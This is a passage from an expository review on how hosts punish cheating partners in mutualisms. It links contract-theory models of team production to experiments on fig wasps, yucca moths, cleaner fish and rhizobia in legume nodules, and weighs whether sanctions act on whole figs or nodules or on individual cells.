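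*Contract Theory* also notes that groups can often come close to the best result without an outside owner if one member's effort departs slightly from the ideal in a way that makes cheating easier to trace. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that when each of *n* people makes a single choice about effort, a rule that reaches the best result exactly and balances the budget generally exists only if output has more than *n*/(*n* − 1) measurable dimensions. Two dimensions are therefore enough for any group of three or more, but one is never enough, and a host that responds only to the amount of nitrogen has just one.

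Team size matters in the economic models, as it does in nodules. In *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) found that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer sees only joint output.

### Why a threat works on people and not on bacteria

A cut-off works best when one person produces the output alone. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives two conditions under which it solves the problem completely: a worker who puts in the right effort can be certain of avoiding punishment, and the employer can be certain that an output below the cut-off means the worker slacked. In a mixed module, a cooperator cannot be certain of avoiding punishment, since its partner may cheat. The host's response to low output also falls on founders that did not cause it.

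Chance weakens the group penalty further. In the workshop, any shortfall costs each person the full 90 cents. If the weather or a broken machine also affected income, doing slightly less would only slightly raise the risk of missing the target, so people would again be tempted to do it. A nodule's output also depends on things its occupants do not control, such as soil temperature.

The lecture sets out what economists call the informativeness principle: an extra signal is worth using if it adds anything to what the employer already knows about a worker's effort, even if it is very noisy. For a legume, such a signal might be the amount of nitrogen that a single plant cell receives from the bacteria inside it. Even a rough response at that scale would benefit the plant, because a cooperator's reward would no longer depend on its partner's behaviour.

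The larger difference is that people, unlike symbionts, can respond to a penalty before it happens. In Holmström's model, the employer can predict from the contract alone how hard a worker will work. If the five people in the workshop understand the rule and trust each other to work, they reach the target and nobody pays the penalty. If they are all idle, they can meet, agree to start working at the same time, and escape the bad outcome in a day.

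Bacteria and wasps cannot anticipate a sanction, so it changes how common cheating is only by changing which of them leave descendants. The host therefore has to carry out the sanction, and under the cut-off it also punishes cooperators that share a module with a cheat. Suppose 1% of founders are cheats and each module has five unrelated founders. About 4.9% of modules then contain a cheat, and the host punishes every founder in them, about four out of five of which are cooperators. The sanction still selects against cheating, because the average fitness is 1.57 for cooperators and 1.00 for cheats.

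If half of the founders are cheats, the same rule has the opposite effect. Only one cooperator in sixteen has four cooperating partners. Cooperators average 0.85 while cheats still get 1.00, so each generation contains fewer cooperators than the last.

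## Free riders inside a fig

Several wasps often lay their eggs in the same fig, and a fig is easier to experiment on than a nodule. A researcher can turn a fig wasp into a cheat by keeping her away from pollen, then count all her offspring by opening one fig. Biologists in Panama did this first with one wasp per fig, to measure the sanction, and then with two, to see which wasp it harmed.

### How a tree punishes a wasp that brings no pollen

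A foundress wasp squeezes into a fig through a narrow opening, lays her eggs, and dies there. If she carries pollen, she puts it on flowers with and without her eggs. A flower with an egg can grow into a gall, a swollen chamber that feeds one larva. The young wasps mature some weeks later and mate inside the fig, and the daughters leave with pollen to look for another tree in flower.

In the species described here, the tree therefore needs wasps as well as seeds, because the daughters carry its pollen to other trees. A fig with larvae but no seeds still has some value to the tree, and trees often keep such figs.

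Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, measured how a wasp fares if she lays eggs without pollinating, using six Panamanian fig species. To produce pollen-free wasps, they opened ripening figs and removed the pollen-bearing male flowers before the females had left their galls. They put a single wasp, with or without pollen, into each flowering fig. The treatment did not reduce the number of eggs a wasp could lay.

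In the four species with active pollinators, a pollen-free wasp lost offspring in two ways. The tree dropped more of the unpollinated figs, and fewer larvae survived to adulthood in those that it kept. Her fitness relative to a pollinating wasp is the product of the two effects:

relative fitness = relative chance that the fig matures × relative number of offspring in a mature fig

In *Ficus citrifolia*, unpollinated figs were 2.8% as likely to mature as pollinated ones, and the unpollinated figs that matured produced 4.9% as many wasps. A pollen-free wasp therefore had about 0.14% of a pollinator's fitness. In *Ficus popenoei*, the two figures were 78% and 88%, so a pollen-free wasp had about two-thirds of a pollinator's fitness. Jandér and Herre define sanction strength as one minus relative fitness, so it was 0.999 in the first species and 0.33 in the second.

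They found neither effect in the two species with passive pollinators. Those wasps can hardly avoid carrying pollen, and all 2,151 that the team caught in the wild carried some.

Dropping a fig affects everything inside it, but the smaller broods are harder to interpret. The tree might send less food to the whole fig, or an unpollinated flower might be a poor place for a larva to grow, for instance because it lacks endosperm, the food tissue that forms in a fertilised seed. In the second case, a pollen-free wasp would have a smaller brood even if another wasp had pollinated the flowers around hers. Like the soybean experiment with one strain per nodule, an experiment with one wasp per fig cannot separate these explanations. The distinction matters because smaller broods accounted for about half of the total loss of fitness in the Panamanian species.

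### Two wasps in one fig

Jandér and colleagues tested the explanations in *Ficus nymphaeifolia*, where the reduction in brood size was large enough to measure reliably. They put two wasps into each fig: two without pollen, two with pollen, or one of each. Two is within the normal range for this species, whose figs usually receive one to three wasps. The second wasp went in five to ten minutes after the first had entered, and in the mixed figs they alternated which kind went first. Mesh bags kept other wasps out.

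They set out four hypotheses, two in which the sanction acts on the whole fig and two in which it acts on single flowers. Each predicts a different combination of results.

| Hypothesis | Offspring of the two wasps in a mixed fig | Pollen-free wasp with a pollinator, compared with another pollen-free partner | Pollinator with a pollen-free wasp, compared with another pollinator |
|---|---|---|---|
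| Whole fig, and one pollinator is enough | Equal | More offspring | The same |
| Whole fig, and supply rises with pollination | Equal | More offspring | Fewer offspring |
| Flower, with some benefit to nearby flowers | Fewer for the pollen-free wasp | More offspring | Fewer offspring |
| Flower only | Fewer for the pollen-free wasp | The same | The same |

To use these predictions, the team needed to know which wasp had mothered each offspring in the mixed figs. They had bred the experimental wasps from figs with a single foundress, so the wasps in each vial were sisters, and had stored some sisters in alcohol for comparison. Wasps inherit mitochondrial DNA only from their mothers. In 19 of the 28 mixed figs, the two foundresses carried different versions of one mitochondrial gene, which identified the mother of every daughter the team sequenced. For the daughters in the other nine figs,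 and for all the sons, the team used microsatellites, short repeated stretches of DNA whose length varies between families.

The researchers aimed to test 20 daughters and 20 sons from each fig. To estimate each wasp's whole brood, they multiplied her share of the sampled daughters by the total number of daughters, did the same for sons, and added the results. In figs with two wasps of the same kind, they assumed that each had produced half the offspring.

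### What the pollen-free wasps gained

The experiment used two trees about a kilometre apart. The main tree supplied 61 of the analysed figs, 23 of them mixed. The second supplied only 12, five of them mixed, because few of its figs were within reach.

In mixed figs on the main tree, the pollen-free wasp and the pollinator each produced almost exactly half of the daughters and half of the sons. On the second tree, the pollen-free wasps tended to produce more than half, though the difference was not statistically significant. On both trees, a pollen-free wasp had significantly more offspring when she shared a fig with a pollinator than when she shared it with another pollen-free wasp.

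If the penalty acted on single flowers, the two foundresses' shares of the brood in mixed figs should have been unequal. Suppose an unpollinated flower was half as likely as a pollinated one to yield an adult wasp. If each foundress laid the same number of eggs and only the pollinator's flowers received pollen, the pollen-free wasp would have produced a third of the brood, but she produced about half. A much weaker effect on single flowers could have gone undetected in 28 figs, but it could not account for most of the brood reduction.

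Jandér and colleagues considered two ways a flower-level penalty might have gone undetected. Pollen tubes might have grown sideways from pollinated flowers into their neighbours, or pollen-free wasps might have chosen flowers that their partner had already pollinated. But in either case, the pollen-free wasp would have had fewer suitable flowers than the pollinator, so she would have been unlikely to produce as many offspring.

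The results on how much pollination a fig needs differed between the trees. On the main tree, a pollinator did about equally well whether or not her partner carried pollen, as expected if one pollinator is enough. On the second tree, a pollinator had significantly more offspring when her partner was also a pollinator, which suggests that the supply rises with the amount of pollination.

The results from the second tree are shaky, however. In two of its five mixed figs, the pollen-free wasp had produced 95% and 100% of the daughters. Lineage did not seem to explain this, because wasps from the same lineages had less lopsided broods in other figs on that tree. In three of the five figs, some offspring had left before collection, so the researchers had to count empty galls and estimate the sex ratio. When they excluded such figs, the results were in the same direction but no longer significant.

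The results from the main tree don't rule out a graded supply either. A second pollinator added a significant number of seeds on the second tree, but on the main tree the increase was small and could have been due to chance. If pollination barely rose there, a supply that depended on it would also have barely risen. Jandér and colleagues suggest that one pollinator may bring a fig most of the way to a full supply and that a second adds a little more.

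In the earlier model, where the reward rose linearly with the average contribution, a founder with one cooperating partner received 1.60 for cooperating and 1.50 for cheating. If one cooperator is enough to secure the full reward of 2 units, the founder still receives 1.60 for cooperating but now receives 2.00 for cheating. A founder that shares a fig with even one pollinator can then do better by not pollinating, provided that the work of pollinating would reduce its net reward.

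The equal broods show how completely a pollinating partner protects a cheat, but not how much the cheat gains by not pollinating. The experiment's pollen-free wasps were normal insects that had no pollen to collect, so they probably missed most of what a natural cheat might gain. Jandér and Herre report that an active pollinator spends 2–5% of her time inside a fig depositing pollen.

### Company also prevents abortion

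Almost no figs aborted in the experiment with pairs. The trees dropped only one of the 25 figs that held two pollen-free wasps, excluding figs where the treatment had failed or caterpillars had attacked. In earlier experiments on the same trees, up to 60% of figs with one pollen-free wasp had aborted. Jandér and colleagues suggest that wasp larvae help to prevent abortion. If so, a pollen-free wasp gets some protection from any partner that lays eggs, even one that also carries no pollen.

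Experiments elsewhere fit this explanation. Guan, Peng and Yang (2007), in *Host sanctions in fig–fig wasp mutualism*, put one or two wasps into each fig, and the wasps in a pair either both carried pollen or both lacked it. Almost every fig that a wasp entered completed its development, and the few that did not each held a single pollen-free wasp. Pairs without pollen still produced much smaller broods than pairs with it, so the presence of a second wasp protected them from abortion but not from the shortage inside the fig.

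Wang, Dunn and Sun (2014), in *Discriminative host sanctions in a fig-wasp mutualism*, also concluded that abortion in *Ficus racemosa* depends on both the number of wasps and the presence of pollen. They found that daughters died at a higher rate than sons in unpollinated figs. A sanction can therefore affect some larvae in a fig more than others without distinguishing between their mothers. A sanction that punished only the cheat in a mixed fig would have to harm her daughters and spare the pollinator's.

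### Smaller offspring

Counting offspring misses part of the penalty if the survivors are in poor condition. In *Fitness reduction for uncooperative fig wasps through reduced offspring size*, Jandér, Dafoe and Herre weighed daughters from the one-wasp experiments. In three of the actively pollinated species, daughters from unpollinated figs weighed 50–80% as much as those from pollinated figs. In *F. popenoei*, the species with the weakest sanctions, they were only slightly lighter, and the difference was not significant.

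To find out how much size matters, the team measured more than 9,000 wild wasps, including both foundresses and young females that had just emerged. The foundresses had larger heads on average, so larger wasps seem more likely to reach and enter another fig. The researchers estimated the effect with Bayes' theorem:

chance that a wasp of a given size becomes a foundress = overall chance × (proportion of foundresses of that size ÷ proportion of emerging wasps of that size)

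A daughter's overall chance of becoming a foundress is only 0.3–1.2%, so a small disadvantage in finding another tree can mean far fewer descendants. In *F. nymphaeifolia*, the smaller size of daughters from unpollinated figs reduced their estimated chance to 13% of normal on one tree and 27% on another. These estimates are rough, because on one of the trees the average daughter from an unpollinated fig was below the size range that the team plotted for wild wasps. In *F. popenoei*, daughters from unpollinated figs kept about 94% of their normal chance.

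In *F. nymphaeifolia*, a lone pollen-free wasp had only 16% of a pollinator's fitness because of abortion and smaller broods. If her daughters are also about 20% as likely as a pollinator's to become foundresses, her relative fitness falls to roughly 3%. She therefore has much more to gain from sharing a fig than one would estimate from the number of her offspring alone.

Sharing a fig with a pollinator seems to protect against this part of the penalty too. The team measured the front legs of daughters from the two-wasp experiment. In mixed figs, the daughters of pollen-free wasps were no smaller than those of their pollinating partners. On the main tree, they were also clearly larger than daughters from figs where neither wasp carried pollen. The second tree showed the same tendency, but there were too few figs to be sure. On both trees, one pollinator appeared to be enough to protect the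 daughters' size.

These measurements show that a second part of the sanction also acts on the whole fig. They do not independently confirm the first result, because they came from the same two trees and many of the same figs as the offspring counts. Jandér and colleagues expect closely related figs to behave the same way, because all the actively pollinated Panamanian species they studied drop some unpollinated figs and have smaller wasp broods in those they keep. However, they tested the precision of the sanction in only one species.

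### Pollen-free wasps in the wild

If a pollinating partner protects a cheat, cheats should be more common where wasps usually share figs. Two closely related species seem to fit this prediction. In *F. nymphaeifolia*, 24% of wasps are alone in a fig, and 0.3% of wild wasps carry no pollen. In *F. popenoei*, only 7% are alone and 5% carry no pollen. (The percentage of wasps that are alone is lower than the percentage of figs with one wasp, because each shared fig contains at least two. In *F. nymphaeifolia*, 41% of figs have a single foundress.)

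The difference in the share of pollen-free wasps is probably real, although the lower figure, 0.3%, represents only about four of the 1,422 wasps that Jandér and Herre examined from *F. nymphaeifolia*. They examined more than 5,000 from *F. popenoei*.

Comparing these two species cannot show that sharing causes the difference, because they also differ greatly in how severely they punish cheats. A lone pollen-free wasp loses 84% of her fitness in *F. nymphaeifolia* and 33% in *F. popenoei*, not counting the reduced size of her offspring. Weak punishment alone could explain why more wasps carry no pollen in *F. popenoei*. The wasps might also differ in how much they save by not pollinating, which nobody had measured, or in how often the behaviours needed for pollination fail by accident. Jandér and Herre did not know whether the pollen-free wasps had inherited the trait from their mothers.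 If they had not, punishing them would not make the trait rarer.

Adding the other two actively pollinated species from the same survey makes sharing look less important.

| Fig species | Sanction strength against a lone pollen-free wasp | Wasps alone in a fig | Wild wasps without pollen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F. citrifolia* | 0.999 | 52% | 0.3% |
| *F. nymphaeifolia* | 0.84 | 24% | 0.3% |
| *F. obtusifolia* | 0.56 | 71% | 1.0% |
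| *F. popenoei* | 0.33 | 7% | 5.0% |

Across the four species, pollen-free wasps were rarer where sanctions were stronger, with a correlation of −0.996 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation between how common pollen-free wasps were and the share of wasps that were alone in a fig was only −0.46 and not significant. *F. obtusifolia* wasps are alone about three times as often as those of *F. nymphaeifolia* and about three times as likely to carry no pollen, whereas sharing would predict that they carry pollen more often.

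A rough calculation can combine the two influences by assuming that a pollen-free wasp suffers the full sanction when she is alone and none when she shares a fig. Her average loss is then the sanction strength multiplied by the proportion of wasps that are alone, which comes to 52% in *F. citrifolia*, 40% in *F. obtusifolia*, 20% in *F. nymphaeifolia* and 2% in *F. popenoei*. This makes *F. popenoei* stand out even more, but it ranks the species less accurately than sanction strength alone does, because it predicts more pollen-free wasps in *F. nymphaeifolia* than in *F. obtusifolia* and the survey found fewer.

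Sharing could still matter. Four species are too few to separate two influences, and a correlation of −0.46 is compatible with anything from a strong effect to none. The calculation also assumes whole-fig sanctions in three species where nobody had tested for them. A better test would compare species with equally strong sanctions but different numbers of wasps per fig, or follow wasps of one species as the number sharing a fig changed. If wasps gain an advantage by skipping pollination, Jandér and colleagues expect free riders to spread only until they share figs with each other often enough for sanctions to cancel that advantage, an idea explored in later models.

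### Moths that share a flower

Yuccas and leafflower trees also raise the young of their pollinators, but their pollinators are moths, and the host can drop individual flowers or young fruits. Pellmyr (2003), in *Yuccas, Yucca Moths, and Coevolution*, describes how the moth pollinates yucca flowers and her larvae feed on the developing seeds. Kato, Takimura and Kawakita, in *An obligate pollination mutualism and reciprocal diversification in the tree genus Glochidion*, found a similar arrangement in leafflowers. At night, a small female moth uses her proboscis, or feeding tube, to put pollen on a flower, then lays an egg in it. The larva eats only some of the seeds.

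Moths that lay too many eggs are a greater danger to yuccas and leafflowers than moths that bring no pollen, because the larvae may leave few seeds. Jandér and colleagues cite evidence that both plants selectively abort fruits that moths have overexploited. Yuccas are also more likely to drop poorly pollinated fruits, according to Jandér and Herre.

Flower drop can kill a very large share of the moth's eggs. *Fruit abortion in Yucca elata and its implications for the mutualistic association* (James, Hoffman and colleagues, 1994) reports that a high percentage of pollinated *Yucca elata* flowers abort, killing the eggs inside. *Re-evaluating the role of selective abscission in moth/yucca mutualisms* puts the loss at 95.5% for the eggs of one moth species on *Yucca kanabensis*. But even heavy losses select against moths that lay too many eggs only if their eggs die more often than those of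 moths that lay fewer.

More than one moth commonly lays eggs in the same flower, according to Jandér and colleagues, and this could weaken the connection between how many eggs a moth lays and whether she loses them. Suppose that one moth lays two eggs in a flower, another adds eight, and the plant drops the flower because ten are too many. The first moth loses both of her eggs because of the second. This is the reverse of a mixed fig, where a good partner protects a bad one, although in both cases the plant responds to the whole fig or flower rather than to each insect. Dropping flowers still selects against heavy egg-laying if moths that lay many eggs lose their flowers more often on average, but less efficiently than killing only the extra eggs would.

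### When a partner does the punishing

In the cleaner fish mentioned earlier, *Labroides dimidiatus*, a partner can target the cheater when the host's response cannot. Pairs cheat less often than cleaners working alone, seemingly because the male punishes the female. He is close enough to know which of them bit the client.

Cleaner fish can also learn from punishment. Jandér and Herre describe evidence that the fish cooperate more with a client that has punished them before. A fig wasp cannot learn this way because the sanction falls on her offspring after she has died inside the fig.

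Female wasps of some species fight before entering a fig and inside it, and these fights can greatly affect how many offspring they leave. Fighting could in principle punish wasps that arrive without pollen, but Jandér, Dafoe and Herre link success in fights to body size and do not suggest that wasps attack rivals for lacking pollen.

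## Evidence that some legumes punish the poor strain inside a shared nodule

The bacteria in a nodule live inside many separate plant cells, so a legume could in principle punish one strain and spare another in the same nodule. Microscope studies of *Acmispon*, *Lotus* and *Mimosa* support this idea by showing that plant cells with non-fixing bacteria die early, while those with fixing bacteria survive. Counts of living bacteria support it clearly in *Mimosa* but less clearly in the other two, and experiments on pea suggest that pea plants punish the whole nodule instead.

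### One plant cell, one strain

Daubech, Remigi and colleagues (2017), in *Spatio-temporal control of mutualism in legumes helps spread symbiotic nitrogen fixation*, examined shared nodules of *Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant. The two strains occupied separate sectors of the nodule, and the team never saw a plant cell that held both. The bands that Gage saw in infection threads may help to explain this, because a stretch of thread that holds one strain would release only that strain into the cells around it.

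The nitrogen such a cell receives from its own bacteria therefore depends on one strain. Regus and colleagues (2017), in *Cell autonomous sanctions in legumes target ineffective rhizobia*, proposed the cell-autonomous hypothesis, in which each infected cell responds separately to the bacteria it contains. If those bacteria fix little or no nitrogen, the cell begins senescence (the ageing process that ends in its death) earlier, and fewer of them survive.

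In the earlier model with two founders, a cheat paired with a cooperator received 1.50, because the host rewarded both founders for their average contribution. If the host rewarded each founder's cells separately, the cheat would receive 1.00 and the cooperator 1.60 whatever the other founder did, so sharing a nodule would no longer protect the cheat or harm the cooperator.

As Denison pointed out, killing bacteroids removes a strain's genes directly only where bacteroids can still reproduce. They can in *Lotus*, and about 20% of bacteroids recovered from *Mimosa* nodules can start dividing again.

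### How to tell punishment from losing a competition

A non-fixing strain might be rare in nodules only because it competes badly, not because the plant sanctions it. Using near-isogenic strains makes this less likely. A weak competitor should also fall behind from the start, whereas a sanction should begin only once the plant could be receiving nitrogen from the other strain. If the plant imposes an individual-level sanction, microscopy should show damage to the cells that hold the non-fixer but not to nearby cells. Researchers can also test a strain that fixes nitrogen for one host but not for another. A sanction should make the strain rarer on the second host, whereas a strain that succeeds by competing well might be equally common on both.

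The nodules must also contain both strains. Suppose a researcher inoculates a plant with a mixture of a fixing and a non-fixing strain, grows 100 colonies from each of four nodules, and finds that 100 of the 400 colonies are non-fixers. Those 100 might all come from one nodule that contains only non-fixers, or 25 might come from each nodule. Only the second result would be evidence about what happens to a strain in shared nodules.

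### Dying cells beside healthy ones

Regus and colleagues examined the fine structure of nodules from two species. They gave *Acmispon strigosus*, a small Californian legume, natural strains that differ in how much nitrogen they fix, and gave *Lotus japonicus* near-isogenic strains that differ only in that ability. In both species, nodule cells that held ineffective strains aged early.

In plants that received a mixture, only the cells with ineffective bacteria appeared to be undergoing programmed cell death. Their vacuoles, which are large fluid-filled sacs, had collapsed, and the membranes around the bacteroids had burst and released them into the cell. The ineffective bacteria also showed structural signs of poor survival.

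The mixed plants are the more useful comparison because the cells that die and the cells that survive share one root system, like the paired nodules in the soybean experiment. A nitrogen shortage in the whole plant therefore cannot explain why only some cells die. But microscope images of damaged bacteria do not show how many descendants each strain would leave in the soil.

Daubech and colleagues also counted living bacteria. They studied *Cupriavidus taiwanensis*, which lives in *Mimosa* nodules, and made a non-fixing strain by deleting *nifH*, the gene that Westhoek and colleagues disrupted in their pea strain. They made the fixing strain glow green and the non-fixing strain glow red. The two competed equally well in liquid culture, where neither fixes nitrogen.

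When the researchers gave each plant about a million bacteria, split equally between two strains, the strains formed equal numbers of nodules, and 97% of the nodules held only one strain. To get more mixed nodules, they grew seedlings on agar plates and gave each plant 10 billion bacteria of each strain.

Fourteen days later, the mixed nodules contained similar numbers of the two strains. By day 35, fixing bacteria outnumbered non-fixing bacteria by about 80 to 1 on average, so the non-fixers had fallen from about half of the population to a little over 1%. A sanction that affected both strains equally would have left the proportions roughly unchanged.

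To find out where the loss occurred, the team used a dye that stains dead bacteria. In nodules that held only non-fixers, bacteroids began to die between days 16 and 21, and all were dead by day 35. Bacteroids in nodules that held only the fixing strain survived. In mixed nodules, both strains were alive on day 14, but by day 35 the dye marked only the non-fixing bacteroids. The non-fixers started dying at about the time the fixing strain's nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, became fully active.

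These results fit a sanction much better than a general weakness in the non-fixing strain, which entered as many nodules as the fixing strain and did just as well for the first two weeks. The fixing strain always carried the green marker in these mixtures, so the markers could have affected the result, but this is unlikely because the two strains grew equally well in culture and in young nodules.

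Sharing a nodule did not visibly protect the non-fixers. Fixers outnumbered non-fixers by up to 28 times on average in nodules that held one strain each, and by 80 times in mixed nodules. The two figures come from different growing conditions and very different doses, so they do not show that sharing made the penalty worse.

Nodules that held only non-fixers still yielded about five million living bacteria each on day 35, although all their bacteroids were dead. Daubech and colleagues suggest that the survivors were in infection threads and in the zone where bacteria enter new cells. A sanction that acts through infected cells might not reach bacteria in those places.

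The team also infected 20 plants with about one fixing bacterium for every hundred non-fixing ones, crushed the nodules after 35 days, and used the contents to infect 20 more. After four rounds, nearly all the bacteria were fixers. The sanctions were therefore strong enough to spread nitrogen fixation under these conditions, but the experiment did not test whether they act inside a nodule. Few nodules would have been mixed at that dose, and sanctions on whole nodules could have produced the same rise.

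### Whether the plant kills the non-fixers

In the peer-review exchange that *eLife* published on the *Mimosa* study, the handling editor, Wenying Shou, objected that the plant might not be responding to the non-fixers at all. Plant cells that hold non-fixers might do badly simply because they receive no nitrogen, and the bacteria inside would then do badly as a result. Biologists call this partner-fidelity feedback.

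Daubech and colleagues replied that cells in a nodule exchange nutrients, so a single cell is unlikely to starve because of its own bacteria, but they accepted that their results could not rule this out. Whether the cell starves makes little difference to the evolution of the bacteria. Either way, a strain loses descendants and its neighbours in the same nodule do not, because the plant cells that house it respond badly to a lack of nitrogen.

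The team raised another possibility that would matter more. When rhizobia become bacteroids, they change which genes they use and devote their metabolism to fixing nitrogen. That change might itself kill a bacterium that lacks a working nitrogenase. The non-fixers would then die of their own defect rather than from punishment by the plant.

The argon experiment in soybean avoided this problem by using normal bacteria, but this method would be hard to use within a nodule because the gas would reach both sectors.

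Denison, who reviewed the paper, questioned whether the mutant was a realistic cheat, because it did not appear to use the resources it saved to reproduce more. Even on day 14, it was no more numerous than the nitrogen-fixing strain. Daubech and colleagues suggested that the saving was too small to detect, or that some early control by the plant cancelled it out.

Denison thought the penalty was severe enough to outweigh any likely benefit of diverting resources from nitrogen fixation. But he pointed out that nodule-forming strains that fix no nitrogen are rarer in nature than strains that fix a little. A strain that fixed half as much as its neighbour and reproduced faster might not trigger the same response.

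### Nineteen shared nodules in *Lotus*

*Lotus japonicus alters in planta fitness of Mesorhizobium loti* (Quides, Stomackin and colleagues, 2017) compared a normal strain with two near-isogenic mutants, one that fixes roughly half as much nitrogen and one that fixes none. All three grew at similar rates in culture. When each strain had a plant to itself, the normal strain eventually reached larger numbers per nodule than the non-fixer in both a growth chamber and a greenhouse, but clearly larger numbers than the half-fixer only in the growth chamber.

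The team then gave 96 greenhouse plants the normal strain mixed with one of the mutants. They crushed a sample of nodules after four or seven weeks and told the strains apart by colony colour. Of the 97 nodules in the results, 19 contained both strains.

| Mutant in the mixture | Normal strain's approximate share of the mixture | Nodules in the results | Nodules with both strains |
|---|---|---|---|
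| Half-fixer | 50% | 26 | 5 |
| Non-fixer | 30% | 27 | 5 |
| Half-fixer | 10% | 20 | 6 |
| Non-fixer | 5% | 24 | 3 |

In 15 of the 19 mixed nodules, the normal strain had a larger share than it had in the mixture poured on the plant. Quides and colleagues took this as support for sanctions within nodules, but the comparison overstates the evidence for them. If one bacterium of each strain founds a nodule, the normal strain starts with half the population there, even if it made up only 5% of the mixture. Without any sanction, it would still have a share of about 50% in the nodule, ten times its share of the mixture. Fourteen of the 19 mixed nodules came from mixtures in which the normal strain was the minority, so in many of them it might have exceeded its share of the mixture without any sanction.

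The team also calculated the normal strain's average share for each plant across mixed and single-strain nodules. That share was significantly higher than expected in only one of eight comparisons and significantly lower in another, both with the non-fixer. None of the four comparisons with the half-fixer was significant, so the experiment does not show whether a mediocre strain can avoid punishment by sharing a nodule with a good one. Quides and colleagues thought sanctions might work less well against mediocre strains, or where the good strain is greatly outnumbered.

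The normal strain also appeared in more nodules than expected in seven of the eight comparisons. Pea and *Mimosa* showed no such preference between near-isogenic strains. Because the bacteria do not fix nitrogen when they enter the root, Quides and colleagues suggested that the plant aborts some poor nodules before researchers can count them.

### Wild strains that differ in many ways

Strains in natural soil also differ in how they signal, grow and compete. Montoya, Wendlandt and colleagues (2023), in *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms*, studied eight wild strains, ranging from useless to highly beneficial, from *Acmispon wrangelianus*. They made a red and a green version of each strain and tested all 28 possible pairs, swapping the colours within each pair.

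Strains that were more beneficial to the plant did better at each stage. They formed more nodules, left more living bacteria in nodules they occupied alone (*p* = 0.027), and made up a larger share of the bacteria in mixed nodules (*p* = 0.016). Montoya and colleagues describe these stages as a series of sieves. Even if a plant cannot keep out every poor strain, it can still reduce the numbers of those that get in.

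The mixed-nodule result avoids the pooling problem of the *Lotus* averages because it comes only from nodules that visibly contained both colours. The team took at most one such nodule from each plant in two of the experiment's eight blocks. Each block had 28 strain pairs in two colour arrangements, so the sample contained at most 112 mixed nodules. The true number was probably lower, because the two useless strains formed few or no nodules when paired with better strains. The statistical test used only the eight strain averages.

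The result also does not prove that the plant punished the poorer strains, because a strain that fixes nitrogen well might also multiply well inside a nodule. Growth in culture did not predict which strains formed the most nodules, but strains may grow differently in a plant. The experiment used only one plant genotype, so it could not test whether a strain did worse on a host for which it fixed less nitrogen.

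### Four host lines and nine pairs of strains

In *Host control by Acmispon strigosus constrains fitness gains of ineffective Bradyrhizobium symbionts in mixed infections*, Wendlandt, Avelar-Barragan and colleagues (2024) did vary the host, using four plant lines from different parts of California. They also used six *Bradyrhizobium* strains, three expected to be effective and three expected to be ineffective. Each plant received a single strain, an equal mixture of one strain from each group, or sterile water. The team harvested the 512 plants after six to nine weeks.

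Researchers obtained results from 478 nodules on plants given a mixture of two strains. For most of these nodules, they tested about 100 colonies on plates containing an antibiotic that only one strain could resist.

| Strain | Did it help the plant grow? | Average living bacteria per nodule when alone | Average share when mixed with an effective strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 6.1 million | 2.8% |
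| 187 | No | 660,000 | 1.1% |
| CW01 | On two of the four plant lines | 1.8 million | 7.7% with CW09, 17.5% with 49, 74.5% with 138 |
| 49 | Yes | 4.5 million | The remainder |
| CW09 | Yes | 390,000 | The remainder |
| 138 | Yes | 63,000 | The remainder |

According to the article's summary, ineffective strains always had lower relative fitness than beneficial ones in mixed infections. That holds for strains 2 and 187, whose shares were far below the 50% expected if both partners did equally well, and strain 2 did significantly better than strain 187. But CW01 made up about three-quarters of the bacteria when its partner was strain 138.

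The article does not report how many of the 478 nodules contained both strains. According to the accompanying dataset, *Data from: Host control by Acmispon strigosus* (2024), the team added up the colonies from up to four nodules per plant before calculating a strain's share. A share of 2.8% could therefore mean that strain 2 was a small minority in every nodule, or that it had about one nodule in 36 to itself and shared none. The mixed nodules could be counted from the dataset, which lists the colonies of each strain for every nodule. The *Lotus* plants received a similar dose, and about a fifth of their nodules were mixed. The same rate would give roughly 90 mixed nodules here, but this is only a guess, because both the plant and the bacteria were different.

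The low shares of strains 2 and 187 could therefore have arisen without sanctions inside nodules. Those strains might have entered few nodules, or lost to the other strain after entering. They were not poor at multiplying in general. When each strain was alone, strain 2 reached nearly 100 times the population of effective strain 138, and across the six strains the effective ones had no advantage. The presence of an effective strain must have changed the outcome, but the pooled counts do not show whether this happened at entry or inside the nodule.

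Strain CW01 helped two of the plant lines to grow but not the other two, so a sanction should have made it rarer on the second pair. Wendlandt and colleagues found no such difference (*p* = 0.75). CW01's share depended on which strain accompanied it, and was largest alongside strain 138, which multiplied least when alone. This looks more like competition between bacteria than punishment by the plant.

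The CW01 figures are less reliable than the others. When the team retested some colonies they had first identified as effective strains, about half appeared to be CW01, so they concluded that CW01 might have been even more common than they reported.

### What the poor strain costs the plant

Wendlandt and colleagues also asked whether plants grew less when an ineffective strain did well. Plants that received strain 2 grew about as well as plants that received strain 187, even though strain 2 was more common in the nodules. The researchers concluded that differences in the success of ineffective strains had a negligible effect on the host.

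Some plants grew less with a mixture than with the effective strain alone. One line reached 62% of the expected weight with 49 as the effective strain, and another reached 61% with CW09. But the losses depended on the effective strain, not the ineffective one, and most combinations showed no clear loss.

In Montoya and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, plants grew better than expected when the more beneficial strain formed a larger share of the nodules. The two results are compatible, because that benefit depended on which strain formed the nodules, and the pairs included strains of very different quality. Strains 2 and 187 were both useless to the plant and rare in the sampled nodules. A difference between 2.8% and 1.1% would be hard to detect in plant weight, even if a non-fixer that became common would harm the plant greatly.

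## Evidence that other legumes punish the whole nodule

When a pea nodule holds one strain that fixes nitrogen and one that does not, the plant seems to cut back the whole nodule, and the cells housing the two strains decline together. Underwood and colleagues concluded this from the most direct test in pea. But a larger experiment in pea found a modest advantage for the fixing strain, and the results from alfalfa, common bean and soybean do not fit a single pattern either.

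### A punishment that depends on the alternatives

Pea plants cut back a mediocre strain only when better ones are present, a response called conditional sanctioning. Westhoek, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional sanctioning in a legume-Rhizobium mutualism*, demonstrated it with three near-isogenic strains: a good fixer, a non-fixer and a mediocre strain that fixes 30 to 43% as much as the good one, depending on the measurement. The mediocre strain's nodules stayed small and white when the good strain was also present, and their carbon supply fell before any difference in size appeared. This makes sense for the plant, because a fixed standard could lead it to cut off a mediocre strain that was its only source of nitrogen.

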